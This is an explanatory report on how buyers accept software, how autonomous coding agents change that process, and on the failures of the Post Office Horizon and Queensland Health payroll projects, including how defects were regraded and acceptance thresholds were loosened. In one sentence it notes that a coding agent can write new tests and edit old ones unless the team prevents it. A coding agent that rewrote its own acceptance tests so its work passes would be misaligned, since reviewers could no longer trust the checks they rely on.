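# Accepting software from autonomous coding agents: lessons from failed procurement

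## How buyers accept software, and what coding agents change

Acceptance is the buyer's formal decision that delivered work meets the contract. In a software project it usually triggers payment, starts the warranty and limits what the buyer can claim later. Large organisations have got this decision wrong for decades. The British Post Office, Queensland's public health service and the Canadian federal government each put a system into use after some form of testing and approval, and each system then harmed people who worked with it or were paid through it.

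Coding agents make the decision whether to accept software more frequent and probably harder. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and changes code over many steps with little human direction. A team can run a fleet of agents that produces more code than the team can read. Procurement officers have long had to accept work they could not fully inspect. They rely on criteria fixed in advance, independent checkers and inspections at set points during the work. It is unclear how much of this still works when the supplier is a fleet of agents.

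### One contract from start to finish

Suppose a city buys a payroll program. The contract starts from requirements, or statements of what the program must do, and the developer turns these into a specification detailed enough to program from. The two sides also agree on acceptance criteria, the conditions the delivered work must meet before the city accepts it. One criterion might be that the program gets all of 500 sample payslips right, and another that no serious defect is unresolved on the day the city decides.

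Testing then proceeds in layers. *Greater Emphasis On Testing Needed To Make Computer Software More Reliable* (1983), an audit of US federal agencies by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), uses the usual names for them. A unit test exercises one program by itself, an integration test checks whether several programs work together, and a system test checks the whole system against the users' requirements. The acceptance test comes last. Users generally run it, comparing the system with its original requirements and with their current needs, which may have changed since the requirements were written. In user acceptance testing, future users try their real tasks before launch. For example, payroll clerks might run a full pay period.

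Testing comes late in a project, so earlier delays leave less time for it. GAO found projects that had allowed too little time for testing and then cut tests to deliver on schedule. At one agency, a programmer judged a payroll change to be minor and skipped the required unit and system tests. The resulting error cost $10,000 in computer processing, and field offices had to go through about 5,000 pay accounts by hand.

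Tests produce a list of defects, each graded by severity, such as high, medium or low. The contract often allows the buyer to accept a product with a certain number of lower-grade defects still open. The acceptance of Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, depended on such grades. The buyer then accepts the program, rejects it, or accepts it on condition that the supplier fixes named faults by a set date. After acceptance, the buyer pays, and the supplier repairs defects at its own expense during a warranty period.

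### A program can follow the wrong rule perfectly

Engineers separate two kinds of checking. Verification asks whether the software matches its specification. Validation asks whether it does what its users need.

Suppose the specification requires the payroll program to pay time and a half for every hour beyond forty in a week, but the city's agreement with its union grants overtime for every hour beyond eight in a day. A gardener who works four ten-hour days has worked forty hours, so the program pays no overtime. Under the agreement, the city owes the overtime rate on two hours of each day, or eight hours in all. At $30 an hour, the missing half-rate comes to 8 × $15, or $120 a week. The program has no bug in the ordinary sense, and it will pass any verification test because it does what the specification requires.

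Whether the 500 sample payslips catch this error depends on how the testers got the correct answers. If they calculated them from the specification, the program passes all 500. If they took them from correct payslips from the old system, the error shows up, as long as the sample includes someone who works ten-hour days. GAO made the same distinction when it observed that developers can make mistakes both in deciding what a program should do and in writing it. It described one agency that did not discover in testing that a system would not work as its users intended, and had to redesign it after launch.

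### What acceptance does in law

US federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), whose Part 46 governs quality and acceptance. In 2025 the FAR Council, which maintains the regulation, began posting model replacement text, and virtually every agency has adopted it while formal rulemaking continues, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). By late September 2026 the Council had begun eight of twelve rulemakings. Neither the first batch, as listed by the SBA Office of Advocacy (a federal office that represents small firms), nor the second included Part 46. The codified *Part 46* therefore has not been formally replaced, but agencies work from the model version, *FAR Overhaul*, which barely differs from it on acceptance.

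A standard contract clause, *Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* (1996), makes acceptance "conclusive, except for latent defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud", or where the contract provides otherwise. The Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 46 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025) keeps that wording after the overhaul. A latent defect is one that a reasonable inspection at acceptance would not have found. That test is awkward to apply when nobody had time to read the code. Where an exception applies, the government can make the contractor correct the work at no extra cost or repay a fair part of the price. The clause covers fixed-price supplies. Contracts that pay for programmers' hours use other inspection clauses, so the rule on finality varies with the type of contract.

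A defect on the buyer's own test list is not latent, so the rules on accepting work with known defects matter as much as the finality clause. Under *FAR Overhaul*, a defect is critical if it is likely to endanger people or stop a vital mission, major if it is likely to cause failure or materially reduce usability, and minor otherwise. The contracting officer, the official with authority to bind the government, ordinarily must reject work with a critical or major defect. The officer may still accept it for reasons such as economy or urgency, but only after technical staff have advised that the item is safe and will do its job, and the office responsible for the technical requirements has agreed. The officer must also obtain a price reduction or something else of value in return. If the acceptance is conditional, the government should generally withhold at least enough money to finish the work.

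The office that administers the contract can usually accept minor faults on its own, and usually without amending the contract. Regrading a fault from major to minor therefore changes who may approve it and whether the supplier pays anything for it, even though the software hasn't changed.

Contracts provide otherwise mainly through warranties, and the model text distinguishes warranties that cover only verification from those that also cover validation. If the government specified the design, the contractor usually has to correct only poor workmanship and failures to meet the specification. If the contractor chose the design, the warranty also covers whether the design is useful. If a federal agency had dictated the forty-hour overtime rule, it would probably have to pay for the correction itself.

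State law governs sales between private parties, and nearly every state has enacted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute, for sales of goods. Under New York's version, *What Constitutes Acceptance of Goods* (New York State Senate, 2014), a buyer who has had a reasonable chance to inspect the goods and fails to reject them has accepted them, even without signing anything. Federal buyers face a milder version of this risk. According to *FAR Overhaul*, acceptance may in some cases be implied by law if the notice of rejection is late.

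Acceptance strengthens the seller's position. The New York State Senate's *Effect of Acceptance; Notice of Breach; Burden of Establishing Breach After Acceptance* (2014) requires a buyer who has accepted to pay the contract rate and to prove any breach. The buyer also loses every remedy unless they notify the seller within a reasonable time. But acceptance does not by itself end a claim for damages, and in this respect the UCC is more lenient to buyers than the federal clause.

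The UCC also lets a buyer undo an acceptance. Under the New York State Senate's *Revocation of Acceptance in Whole or in Part*, the fault must substantially impair the value of the goods to the buyer. The buyer must also have either reasonably assumed that the seller would cure the fault, which the seller then failed to do, or missed it because it was hard to discover or because the seller gave assurances. The federal exception for latent defects does not require substantial impairment. A UCC buyer must also act within a reasonable time, and before the goods have changed substantially for reasons other than their own defects. That last condition suits software poorly, because its owners may modify it every week.

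Courts have not settled whether the UCC covers software. They ask whether a deal is predominantly for goods or for services, and Gottlieb (2015) noted in *Installation Failure* that they have reached no national consensus on whether software is a good or a service. The 2022 amendments to the model code apply the UCC to the goods portion of a mixed deal even where services predominate, according to Law360's *Mass. Bill May Alter Deals Involving Both Goods And Services*. The amendments do not settle whether a custom program is a good.

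### Independent checkers, milestones and hold points

A buyer who cannot judge the work alone can hire someone else to check it. When the checker is separate from the developer, this is called independent verification and validation (IV&V). IEEE 1012, the engineering standard on the subject, distinguishes three kinds of independence.

Technical independence means that the checkers did not build the system and form their own understanding of the problem. For the payroll program, they would read the union agreement themselves instead of starting from the developer's specification. Managerial independence means that they answer to a separate organisation, choose what to examine and how, and report their findings without needing the developer's approval first. Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organisation controls their budget, so nobody under schedule pressure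 can end the checking by diverting its funds. The standard also recognises weaker arrangements, down to checkers who work side by side with the developers. Even checkers who are independent in all three ways can only report what they find, and someone else decides whether to launch.

*FAR Overhaul* describes complex items as having qualities "not wholly visible in the end item", so the buyer has to establish conformity progressively during the work. Software of any size fits that description. The buyer can inspect the work at milestones, which are defined points for deciding on payment or permission to continue. The city might pay 20 per cent of the price when it approves the design, 40 per cent when system testing ends and the rest at acceptance. This schedule gives the supplier cash and the buyer some leverage. It also gives the supplier a reason to declare a milestone reached, and a project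 manager who has promised superiors a date may want to do the same.

Hold points are stricter than milestone payments because a step marked as a hold point may not begin until a named person or body releases it. The developer can keep building while the city withholds a milestone payment over a failed test. But if the city has made the first live pay run a hold point, nobody gets a payslip from the new program until the named official signs.

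### How teams accept an agent's work

Most software teams already had a routine way of accepting code changes before agents arrived, and they have largely fitted agents into it. A person assigns the agent an issue, which is a short written description of a bug or a wanted feature. The agent reads the existing code, makes its changes on a separate copy, runs tests, revises, and then opens a pull request. This is a proposed code change submitted for review, with the altered lines marked and usually a summary of what the agent did.

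Opening the pull request starts the project's automated tests. A reviewer then reads the change and may ask for revisions, which the agent makes. A maintainer, a person responsible for the project, decides whether the change goes in. If the maintainer approves, someone merges the pull request, which adds the change to the shared code. In some projects, merged code reaches users within minutes.

The issue corresponds to the requirements in the city's contract, the automated tests to the acceptance criteria, review to inspection and the merge to acceptance. These matches are inexact. An issue may be only three sentences long, which leaves the tests as the closest thing to a specification. Those are mostly unit and integration tests, which verify the change but don't validate it. Validation happens only if the reviewer asks whether the change is what users wanted. Unless the team prevents it,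 the agent can also write new tests and edit old ones, whereas few procurement officers would let a supplier rewrite the acceptance test at delivery.

A team can reverse a merge, often in minutes, whereas a buyer who regrets a formal acceptance may need a lawyer. This justifies a lighter check on many changes, but reversing the merge helps less once a change has sent out wrong payslips or deleted records.

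The legal weight of a merge depends on who runs the agent. When an organisation uses agents on its own code, the merge is the only acceptance, and no outside contractor warrants the work. When a contractor uses agents to build software for a client, the contractor merges the code and the client formally accepts the work later. *Inspection of Supplies-Fixed-Price* obliges a federal contractor to offer only work that it has inspected and found to conform to the contract, and to keep records of those inspections. For agent-written software, much of that record would presumably consist of pull requests and their approvals, so its value to the government depends on whether anyone actually reviewed the code.

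### Three ways to pass

A product can pass acceptance and still fail its users. The payroll program with the forty-hour rule does this because it meets criteria that don't capture what users need. The test results are all accurate, and the buyer has a weak claim against the supplier, who delivered what the contract described.

Alternatively, the buyer and the supplier can change the criteria. Suppose the program gets only 460 of the 500 payslips right and the launch date is close. The two sides might agree that 450 is enough, move the difficult cases to a later release, or drop user acceptance testing. The program then conforms to the amended contract. The final test report will show a pass, and readers will have to compare it with the original criteria to see that they were changed.

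The buyer can also leave the criteria unchanged and waive known defects, accepting the program with a list of forty wrong payslips and a promise to fix them. This is the most candid of these options because the defects are written down, and it can be the right choice in an emergency, but it limits the buyer's legal remedies. Because the faults are not latent, a federal buyer has only the price reduction, the withheld money and whatever warranty it negotiated. A UCC buyer can revoke acceptance over those faults only if it was reasonable to believe the promise.

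## Post Office Horizon: accepted with known accounting faults

The British Post Office bought Horizon in the 1990s to move its branches from paper accounts to computers. The system recorded what each counter sold and produced the branch's weekly accounts. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches, and the Post Office expected them to cover any shortfall themselves. The supplier was ICL Pathway, part of a group owned by the Japanese technology company Fujitsu.

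A public inquiry has since published many of the acceptance papers. Much of what follows comes from the submissions the Post Office made to that inquiry in December 2022 to argue its own case. These can be checked against the contracts, which survive, and Fujitsu filed its own submissions the same day.

Fujitsu dates the original contracts to 15 May 1996, after a tender that spring. (The Post Office's submissions give 15 May 1999, evidently a misprint.) The contracts followed the Private Finance Initiative (PFI), a government scheme under which the supplier paid for development and bore the cost of delay, while the customer paid for the service as it used it. The Benefits Agency, which paid state benefits over post office counters, was a joint customer until it pulled out in 1999. A live trial in branches began that May, and on 28 July the Post Office and Pathway signed a replacement contract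 with new acceptance rules.

### The thresholds before and after July 1999

Under the 1996 contract, Horizon failed acceptance if any high or medium fault remained unresolved at the end of the test period. Pathway then had to provide a plan for fixing the fault and a date for another test. The customers could terminate the contract only if the trial's review period ended with at least one high fault or ten medium ones.

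The July 1999 contract barred acceptance if Horizon had one high-severity fault, more than 20 medium ones, or more than 10 medium ones in any one specification. Previously, a single medium fault had been enough to fail the system. The Post Office, in its submissions, describes this change as a lowering of the threshold. In return, under *Schedule A11*, as published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, before acceptance the two sides had to agree a timetable for resolving every medium fault. If Horizon failed, Pathway had three months to repair and resubmit it, and the Post Office could terminate only after a second failure.

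The parties signed these terms two months into the trial, nine days after testers first observed the accounting fault that would occupy both sides for the rest of the year. We can only guess whether anyone set the thresholds with that fault in mind, but acceptance criteria work best when the parties agree on them before seeing any results.

### Incident 376

At the end of each week, a branch produced a cash account, which summarised its receipts, payments, cash and stock. Horizon sent this account to the Post Office's central accounting system, TIP. It also sent a record of each transaction, from which TIP calculated its own version of the cash account. The two versions should have matched, but on 19 July 1999 the Post Office's testers found that for some accounts they did not. This discrepancy became Acceptance Incident 376.

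Keith Baines (1999), who handled the commercial side of Horizon for the Post Office, faxed the incident form to its lawyers that August. The testers wrote that some transactions had never reached TIP, and that others had reached it but were missing from the accounts. A subpostmaster might be asked to make good an error that came from "system failure rather than human failure". The testers had not logged every case because they lacked the staff to check each discrepancy.

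Pathway's analysis, which John Dicks signed on 9 August, found no fault in how Horizon calculated the cash account. Very occasionally, he wrote, a counter saved a transaction without its start time or type, and the program that collected records for TIP rejected these incomplete records. The branch's account was then right, but TIP's copy was missing transactions. Once, however, a change to the product data had kept transactions out of the cash account, which would have made the branch's books wrong. Dicks blamed the data change and saw no fault in Pathway's system.

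He counted six occurrences in two weeks. With 299 branches in the trial, that is six accounts out of 598, or about 1 per cent, which he accepted was unsustainably high for a network of 20,000. Pathway's remedy was for the software to fill in the missing data. It would estimate a missing start time from the transactions just before, and assume an ordinary customer sale if the type was missing.

The two sides graded the fault differently. The Post Office graded it high because it affected the ability to produce an accurate cash account. Dicks graded it medium on his page of 9 August and questioned whether it affected the integrity of the accounts. In another version of the page, which his colleague John Pope signed two days later, the grade was low. The Post Office's submissions describe that change as unexplained. According to the same submissions, Anthony Oppenheim, a Pathway director who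 negotiated the acceptance, conceded to the inquiry in 2022 that the fault was a "show stopper" and that any grade below high was indefensible.

A single high-severity fault was enough for Pathway to fail acceptance, whereas medium faults counted against it only if there were more than twenty in total or more than ten in one specification. Jeremy Folkes, who worked on technical assurance for the Post Office, told the inquiry that this gave Pathway a "massive incentive" to avoid high grades. He remembered Pathway putting more effort into arguing for lower grades than into resolving the faults.

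The list that Baines sent with his fax partly supports him. It contains sixteen incidents whose severity the two sides disputed, and Pathway graded all sixteen lower than the Post Office did. Either side could have been biased. But even by the Post Office's grades, about a dozen were medium, well within the allowance of twenty. Only the three or four incidents on the list that it graded high could stop acceptance.

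Post Office Counters' *Acceptance Board* (1999) set out the terms of reference for a board to which staff could escalate disputes over severity. The board reported to the managing director of the Post Office's counters business. Escalation took these disputes away from the day-to-day negotiators, but the board still relied on whatever evidence the supplier provided.

### From refusal to "deemed" acceptance

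When the trial's review period ended on 16 August 1999, the Post Office had graded three incidents high, and it refused to accept the system. Besides Incident 376, the three included Incident 298, in which counters froze and needed a restart that took them out of use for about 40 minutes. Pathway graded Incident 298 low, using statistics that the Post Office thought were wrong.

Incident 218 concerned the training course for branch managers, which had not equipped them to complete the cash account. Pathway wanted the incident closed. The inadequate training probably made the accounting fault more dangerous, because managers who had never properly learned to balance the books would find it hard to tell the computer's errors from their own. Subpostmasters in the trial warned that because of the software problems "a tragedy was not far away", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office warned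 of Horizon software induced tragedy in 1999*.

On 20 August the two sides signed the first of three supplemental agreements. It set up joint workshops to agree plans for the outstanding faults, with 24 September as the new target date. It also narrowed the second acceptance test, so that Pathway had to resubmit only certain parts of the system and the Post Office could raise only certain faults against them.

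Post Office managers disagreed about what to do next. David Miller polled six of them for his memo of 8 September, *Horizon Acceptance* (1999). Four, including Baines, would "somewhat reluctantly" choose conditional acceptance at the end of the month. The other two, Andy Radka and David Smith, would refuse and use the full period, until 15 November, to force Pathway to perform better.

Miller, who directed the programme for the Post Office, also reported that every counter position was losing an average of half an hour a month to freezes, against the Post Office's stated limit of half an hour per office per year. The main controls for Incident 376 could not be ready until Christmas. Ruth Holleran, who led the work on it, thought its rating could be reduced to medium once a plan was agreed, but she saw "too many important loose ends" and doubted that it would improve enough by the end of September.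 She was still one of the four who favoured conditional acceptance. Miller expected the training fault to be downgraded too, and Pathway recorded its reduction to medium the next day.

On 24 September, Post Office Counters and ICL Pathway agreed in their *Second Supplemental Agreement* (1999) that acceptance "shall be deemed to have been achieved", although Horizon had not passed the July test. The agreement lists thirteen incidents as outstanding, among them 376, 298 and 218. Thirteen medium faults would have been within the July limit of twenty, so by then the parties disagreed only about whether any of them was high rather than medium. Because they deemed acceptance achieved, they did not have to settle that question.

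In exchange, Pathway agreed to carry out a repair plan for each of the thirteen. One clause limited this promise to "reasonable endeavours", even where the plans read like firm obligations. The Post Office could postpone the next stage of the rollout if Pathway missed certain targets in November or January. For the accounting fault, Pathway also agreed to compensate the Post Office for liabilities that arose before a new software control was in place. It also agreed to help satisfy the Post Office's auditors that the incident was no reason to qualify its accounts. None of the clauses gave subpostmasters comparable protection.

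Pathway's first progress payment depended on how many branches Horizon had reached by 13 November. It would be £90 million for at least 1,800 branches, or £80 million for 1,600 to 1,799. The rollout programme attached to the agreement would bring the total to 1,802 in the week of 1 November, but the first accounting targets were not due until 24 November. The Post Office held back a quarter of each progress payment, which gave it some leverage, but a supplier on this schedule still had more to gain from installing the system quickly than from keeping the error rate low.

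The Post Office's board knew that it was accepting an imperfect system. Its minutes from that September recorded serious doubts about the software's reliability and three high-priority incidents still open. John Roberts, then chief executive, told the inquiry he had understood that the faults could be fixed. Folkes, despite his complaints, thought that going cautiously to the next stage was not unreasonable. That is a fair defence of a larger trial, but acceptance also ended the Post Office's right to terminate the contract over a second failed test.

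### From 1.5 per cent to 0.06 per cent

At the last workshop, on 17 September, Pathway proposed that the rollout could resume if no more than 1.5 per cent of cash accounts had discrepancies over four consecutive weeks. That was higher than the 1 per cent it had measured and called unsustainable in August, and much higher than the 0.1 per cent it had then proposed for closing the incident. Some gap between the limits for resuming the rollout and closing the incident was to be expected, since these are different decisions. Baines and Holleran insisted on 0.6 per cent over six weeks, along with several other conditions, and got it.

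The percentages look small until one applies them to the whole network:

| Date | Rate | What the figure was | Faulty accounts a week in 20,000 branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | 1% | Pathway's estimate from the trial | 200 |
| August 1999 | 0.1% | Pathway's proposed limit for closing the incident | 20 |
| 17 September 1999 | 1.5% | Pathway's proposed limit for resuming rollout | 300 |
| 24 September 1999 | 0.6% | Agreed limit | 120 |
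| January 2000 | 0.06% | Rate that Pathway reported | 12 |

Each of the 20,000 branches produced one account a week, so the agreed limit of 0.6 per cent allowed 120 faulty accounts a week. The reported rate of 0.06 per cent gives 12 a week, or about 620 a year. If the faults occurred at random across branches, about 27 per cent of branches would have at least one faulty account in a year at the agreed limit, and about 3 per cent would at the reported rate.

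These figures are only illustrative. The September programme covered 18,527 branches rather than 20,000, and error rates change as software changes. Not every discrepancy became a debt. If Dicks was right, in many cases the branch's own account was correct and only TIP's copy was wrong, and the Post Office could correct others before anyone asked a subpostmaster for money. But the agreed limit applied to faulty accounts in general and did not separate the harmless ones from those that could put a subpostmaster in debt.

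Pathway missed at least one of the November targets. A Post Office paper from about that time, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), calls for more monitoring of the accounting fault. It also calls for Pathway to show that its planned software control would have caught the newly discovered causes of error, improving the design if necessary.

In its submissions, the Post Office says it suspended the rollout in late November, partly over Incident 376. But the September programme had scheduled no installations between 8 November and 24 January, so the suspension seems to have put the restart in doubt without delaying it. The two sides met on 14 January and agreed that the rollout could restart.

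Post Office Counters and ICL Pathway put this in writing on 19 January, in their *Third Supplemental Agreement* (2000). The Post Office gave up its right to postpone, and the rollout resumed on 24 January, the date planned in September.

The January agreement also changed the rules for counting errors. The September target covered nearly fifteen weeks, from 3 October to 14 January, while the new one covered six, from 2 December to 12 January. Several kinds of discrepancy no longer counted towards the 0.6 per cent. One was any error that the Post Office agreed would have been prevented by data controls still in development, as long as those controls were likely to be in use by 24 January. Another was any "Not Data Error", which included invalid entries by branch staff and faults in product data that the Post Office had supplied. The term also covered a class of incident that the agreement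 defines only as one the parties treat as a Not Data Error.

Some of these exclusions were reasonable. Pathway should not be held responsible for the Post Office's bad data, and another exclusion stopped an error from being counted again when it carried over into the next week's opening balance. But excluding faults because a future control would have prevented them meant measuring the planned system instead of the existing one.

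Pathway then reported a rate of 0.06 per cent, which it described in its January progress report as "exactly an order of magnitude better than the target". Its measurements ended on 12 January, as the amended terms required, but it is unclear whether they also used the new exclusions. If the rollout had kept to its programme, about 1,800 branches would have produced some 10,800 accounts in six weeks, so a rate of 0.06 per cent would mean only six or seven faults. That is an improvement on six in 598, but weak evidence for predicting what would happen across ten times as many branches.

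### What the weekly check could not detect

The rate depended on the Post Office's weekly check. Its staff built a cash account from the transactions that TIP had received, compared it with the account Horizon had sent, and reported any difference. Pathway paid £228,000 for this, plus £229 for each discrepancy. The new software control, which arrived around the end of the year, was meant to make similar comparisons automatically.

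The check compared two accounts that both came from Horizon data, so it could not show whether either matched what had happened at the counter. Suppose a customer pays in £200 and a fault makes the counter record the deposit twice. Horizon sends TIP two deposits, and TIP derives an account showing £400. The branch's own cash account also shows £400, so the check finds no discrepancy, even though the subpostmaster's till is £200 short.

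Faults that lost transactions could escape in the same way. The notes to the error table in the January agreement describe one bug that stopped transactions from being generated, while Horizon correctly accounted for those it had stored. If a sale is missing from both records, they still agree. In December, Pathway added a further test to the design, which compared total receipts with total payments. This test could catch a gap that left the two totals unequal, but not one that removed both sides of a transaction.

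The subpostmaster's cash count in the branch was the only comparison of Horizon's records with anything outside the system. An error that the central check could not detect would appear in that count as a shortfall on the subpostmaster's account.

The January agreement set up a lasting procedure for the errors the parties expected to find. Pathway could send the Post Office up to 50 written corrections for each week's accounts instead of repairing faulty records before they reached TIP. It generally owed £100 or £150 per correction. No step in the procedure required either company to tell the affected branch.

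Baines declared the checking period complete on 20 March 2000, after four consecutive weeks with no discrepancy that the new control had missed. He added that Pathway had satisfactorily explained a small number of apparent exceptions. This closed Incident 376 under the September terms. Under the September programme, Horizon was due to be in about 3,900 branches by then.

Closing the incident also ended Pathway's obligation to provide experts on request to explain the root causes of discrepancies. That obligation had begun in January and lasted only until the checking period was over. Cash imbalances continued later that year, though it is unclear whether they had the same cause. A Pathway defect record from that September ends with a hope "for the best" from the next version of the code.

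### What the Post Office was able to see

During the acceptance, the Post Office had no general contractual right to inspect Pathway's defect records (PinICLs). According to the Post Office's submissions, its staff could not search those records in mid-1999. They saw only a 14-entry extract of the calls that branches had made to Pathway's helpdesk, and Folkes did not find it credible. They saw high-level designs but never the detailed designs or the code. Pathway also did not share basic quality figures, such as how many bugs its own testing had found. Folkes compared the arrangement to "trust me, I'm a doctor".

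These gaps weakened the Post Office's position in the argument over grades. To prove that a fault is serious, a buyer needs to know how often it occurs and what causes it, and Pathway held most of that evidence. The Post Office could still refuse to accept unproven claims. In *Horizon Project*, an undated review sheet published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a panel marked the requirement for accounting integrity as failed because the documents Pathway cited contained no evidence that it had been met.

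Fujitsu, by contrast, argues that restricted access followed from the PFI, which the customers had entered to pass risk to the supplier. One ICL witness said the customers then "wanted to be involved in nearly every decision". Fujitsu also says that the customers never finished specifying their requirements, and that Pathway shared a great deal about defects through release notes, monthly service reviews, spreadsheets of open faults and conversations in shared offices.

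There is evidence for some of this. The contract required Pathway to provide monthly performance reports, and one from September 1998 mentions incomplete transactions that had been "causing concern for some months". That November, Miller himself wrote to colleagues about "significant problems" in the way Horizon passed branch accounts to TIP, the same area as Incident 376, which the testers reported eight months later. Paul Patterson, Fujitsu's European head, went further at the inquiry and said that bugs had been "very well known to all parties" from the start (The Japan Times, 2024). But he joined the company about a decade after the acceptance, so he was not speaking from first-hand knowledge.

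Fujitsu's case is weaker on access to the defect records themselves. Oppenheim wrote in his witness statement that the Post Office had access to them, but under questioning he agreed that he had no evidence of general access. Another Pathway witness, Alan D'Alvarez, said the spreadsheets described each fault briefly, without the detailed analysis. A third inferred that the Post Office knew about a fault in the cash account because a Post Office employee had commented on the defect record, but the Post Office submitted that the employee worked for Fujitsu.

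In August 1998 Pathway set up a task force to deal with defects in EPOSS, the part of Horizon that recorded sales and that the cash account depended on. Staff had been reporting defects faster than the team could clear them. In the most important document that the Post Office says it never saw, the task force reported "significant deficiencies" in the product, its code and its design, and blamed a lack of code reviews for poor workmanship. According to Computer Weekly, the task force concluded that the programmer responsible did not understand simple mathematics or "the most basic rules of programming". A later internal audit recommended that Pathway consider rewriting part or all of EPOSS.

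Pathway decided against a rewrite. Fujitsu says its staff took the recommendation seriously, but judged that only parts of the product were faulty and that new code might bring new faults. A memo from March 1999 compared thirteen possible improvements and gave rewriting the cash account the lowest benefit. David McDonnell, a development manager who had wanted the rewrite, told the inquiry that the ranking should have been reversed. Nobody can now settle the matter by reading the code, because the version from that time is not available.

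Miller accepted that he would have known at the time that the task force existed, but said he first saw its report during the inquiry. Folkes thought the report would have tipped the balance towards abandoning Horizon. John Meagher, another Post Office manager, said he would probably have raised a high-severity incident over it, which would have been enough to block acceptance under the July terms. Folkes and Meagher were speaking more than twenty years later, knowing what Horizon had done. The Post Office has a good case that it did not know how bad the code was, but a much weaker case that it did not know about the accounting faults, because its own testers had described the danger to subpostmasters in July 1999 and its managers had spent two months negotiating over it.

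### The harm, and the state of the inquiry

About 900 Post Office branch operators were convicted between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of shortages that Horizon had falsely recorded, according to The Irish Times (2024). The Post Office repeatedly told courts that the system was reliable. The inquiry heard that Horizon had 29 bugs and defects, some identified as early as November 1999, when the two sides were still measuring the error rate for Incident 376. It is unclear how many of the convictions, if any, resulted from that incident rather than from other faults. In closing submissions to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office's counsel acknowledged that its actions had caused postmasters and their families to suffer, and repeated its apology.

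The inquiry published the first volume of its report, on human impact and compensation, in July 2025. Five further volumes were still unpublished in July 2026, so the inquiry had not yet reported on how the Post Office came to accept Horizon.

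## Queensland Health payroll: launched with known defects

Queensland Health, which runs public hospitals in Queensland, Australia, switched to a new payroll system on 14 March 2010. It had 78,000 staff, according to Ross (2013), of the firm that ran the acceptance tests. In the months after the launch, many of them went unpaid for a time and even more were paid the wrong amount. Less than seven weeks before the launch, the testers had warned in writing that the system would go into use with many faults.

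The state later appointed a retired judge to investigate. He examined 60 witnesses over 36 days of hearings, according to the state's premier (Newman, 2013, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry, Report*). This account relies mainly on the judge's findings in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013), which quotes the project's papers at length.

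In December 2007 the state hired IBM for A$98 million to give several departments shared payroll and finance systems. IBM was to deliver the health payroll first, by 31 July 2008. By October 2008 the state had paid about A$32 million, IBM had met none of the contract's performance criteria, and its forecast for the whole programme had risen to A$181 million. The state then cut the programme back to the health payroll alone. CorpTech, the state's technology agency, managed the contract for Queensland Health.

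The new system combined two commercial products, Workbrain and SAP. Workbrain stored the rosters and calculated what employees had earned for each shift, and SAP used the results to process their pay. The system was meant to replace LATTICE, a payroll system whose supplier had ended support in mid-2008.

### Four rounds of user acceptance testing

Queensland Health hired K. J. Ross & Associates, a software testing firm, to run user acceptance testing. Brett Cowan, who managed the last round for the firm, told the inquiry that the testing was meant to give users confidence that the system would work. Acceptance testing does not cover every function, and the supplier's earlier system and integration tests are supposed to find defects.

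The test plan had four severity grades. A showstopper made a whole component unusable and had no workaround. A major defect stopped an important function from working, and the plan gave incorrect pay as an example. Minor defects had a workaround, and cosmetic ones had little or no effect. The system could enter acceptance testing only when IBM had resolved every showstopper and major defect from the earlier tests. It could exit only when IBM had resolved every showstopper and major defect found during acceptance testing.

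| Round | Dates | Planned end | Defects found | Showstopper or major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | January to 9 April 2009 | Mid-February 2009 | 412 | Not separately reported |
| 3 | 6 May to 17 August 2009 | 26 June 2009 | 1,003 | At least 691 |
| 4 | 3 September 2009 to January 2010 | 5 October 2009 | 1,007 | 819 |

The figure for the first two rounds is the total of 2,422 minus the figures for the other two. IBM argued that raw counts like these are misleading, and some of the entries were duplicates or false alarms. Mark Dymock, IBM's testing manager, put these at about 24 per cent of the major defects, and Cowan's estimate was similar. Removing a quarter of the major defects in round 4 still leaves about 600. The fourth round also ran longer than the third, so the higher count does not prove that the software was getting worse, but a system close to launch should have been producing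 far fewer defects.

K. J. Ross's auditors had identified the cause early. In December 2008 they found that IBM's system testing was incomplete, with 90 test cases not yet run. In March 2009 they reported too little evidence that IBM had finished that testing, so acceptance testers had to do IBM's work. In April they found that many requirements had no test case linked to them. A week later the state accepted IBM's report that system testing was complete.

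IBM kept changing the code for the rest of the year, as defects emerged and the scope grew. It retested the parts it had changed and those it expected the changes to affect, but never repeated the full system test. When Cowan asked for another, John Gower of IBM told him, "System testing has been signed off. We will not go back to that."

Cowan's final report, dated 27 January 2010, said the state could either delay the launch and run a full system and integration test, or accept that defects would surface in live use. He said there would be many, but could not say how many or how serious. His team had covered only 60 per cent of the pay scenarios. If the remaining 40 per cent were equally faulty, they would contain about two-thirds as many defects as the testers had already found, though that estimate may be too high if the testers tried the most troublesome scenarios first. David Manfield,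 the inquiry's independent expert, said he had never seen "such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project".

### Defect or new requirement

IBM used "defect" to mean a failure to do something Queensland Health had asked for within the agreed scope. IBM had to fix defects at its own cost but could charge for new requirements. The two sides argued over this distinction throughout the project because they had never agreed on what the system should do.

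The schedule allowed about a month to define the scope. Another health provider, Mater Misericordiae Health Services, spent three years defining the scope of its own staff system, which succeeded. IBM also skipped part of its usual method. It started from a payroll system built for the state's housing department and asked Queensland Health how its needs differed.

Gower told the inquiry that if an award (the legal document that sets pay and conditions) contained a rule that Queensland Health had not passed on, the system would not apply it. Some state officials assumed instead that IBM, having promised a payroll system, had to deliver one that paid people correctly, whatever the scope documents omitted. Chesterman called this view "unjustified and grossly negligent", because IBM had clearly stated the limits of what it was building. He also thought it reflected poorly on IBM that it had set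 limits under which no payroll could work.

A traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the design, the code and the test that checks it, normally settles such arguments. IBM drew one up and pressed Queensland Health to sign it before acceptance testing. Queensland Health refused because signing would have meant accepting the incomplete scope. The state would then probably have had to pay for fixes to many wrong payslips as new requirements. The table caused so much trouble that Bill Doak, who directed the project for IBM, called it "The Apple".

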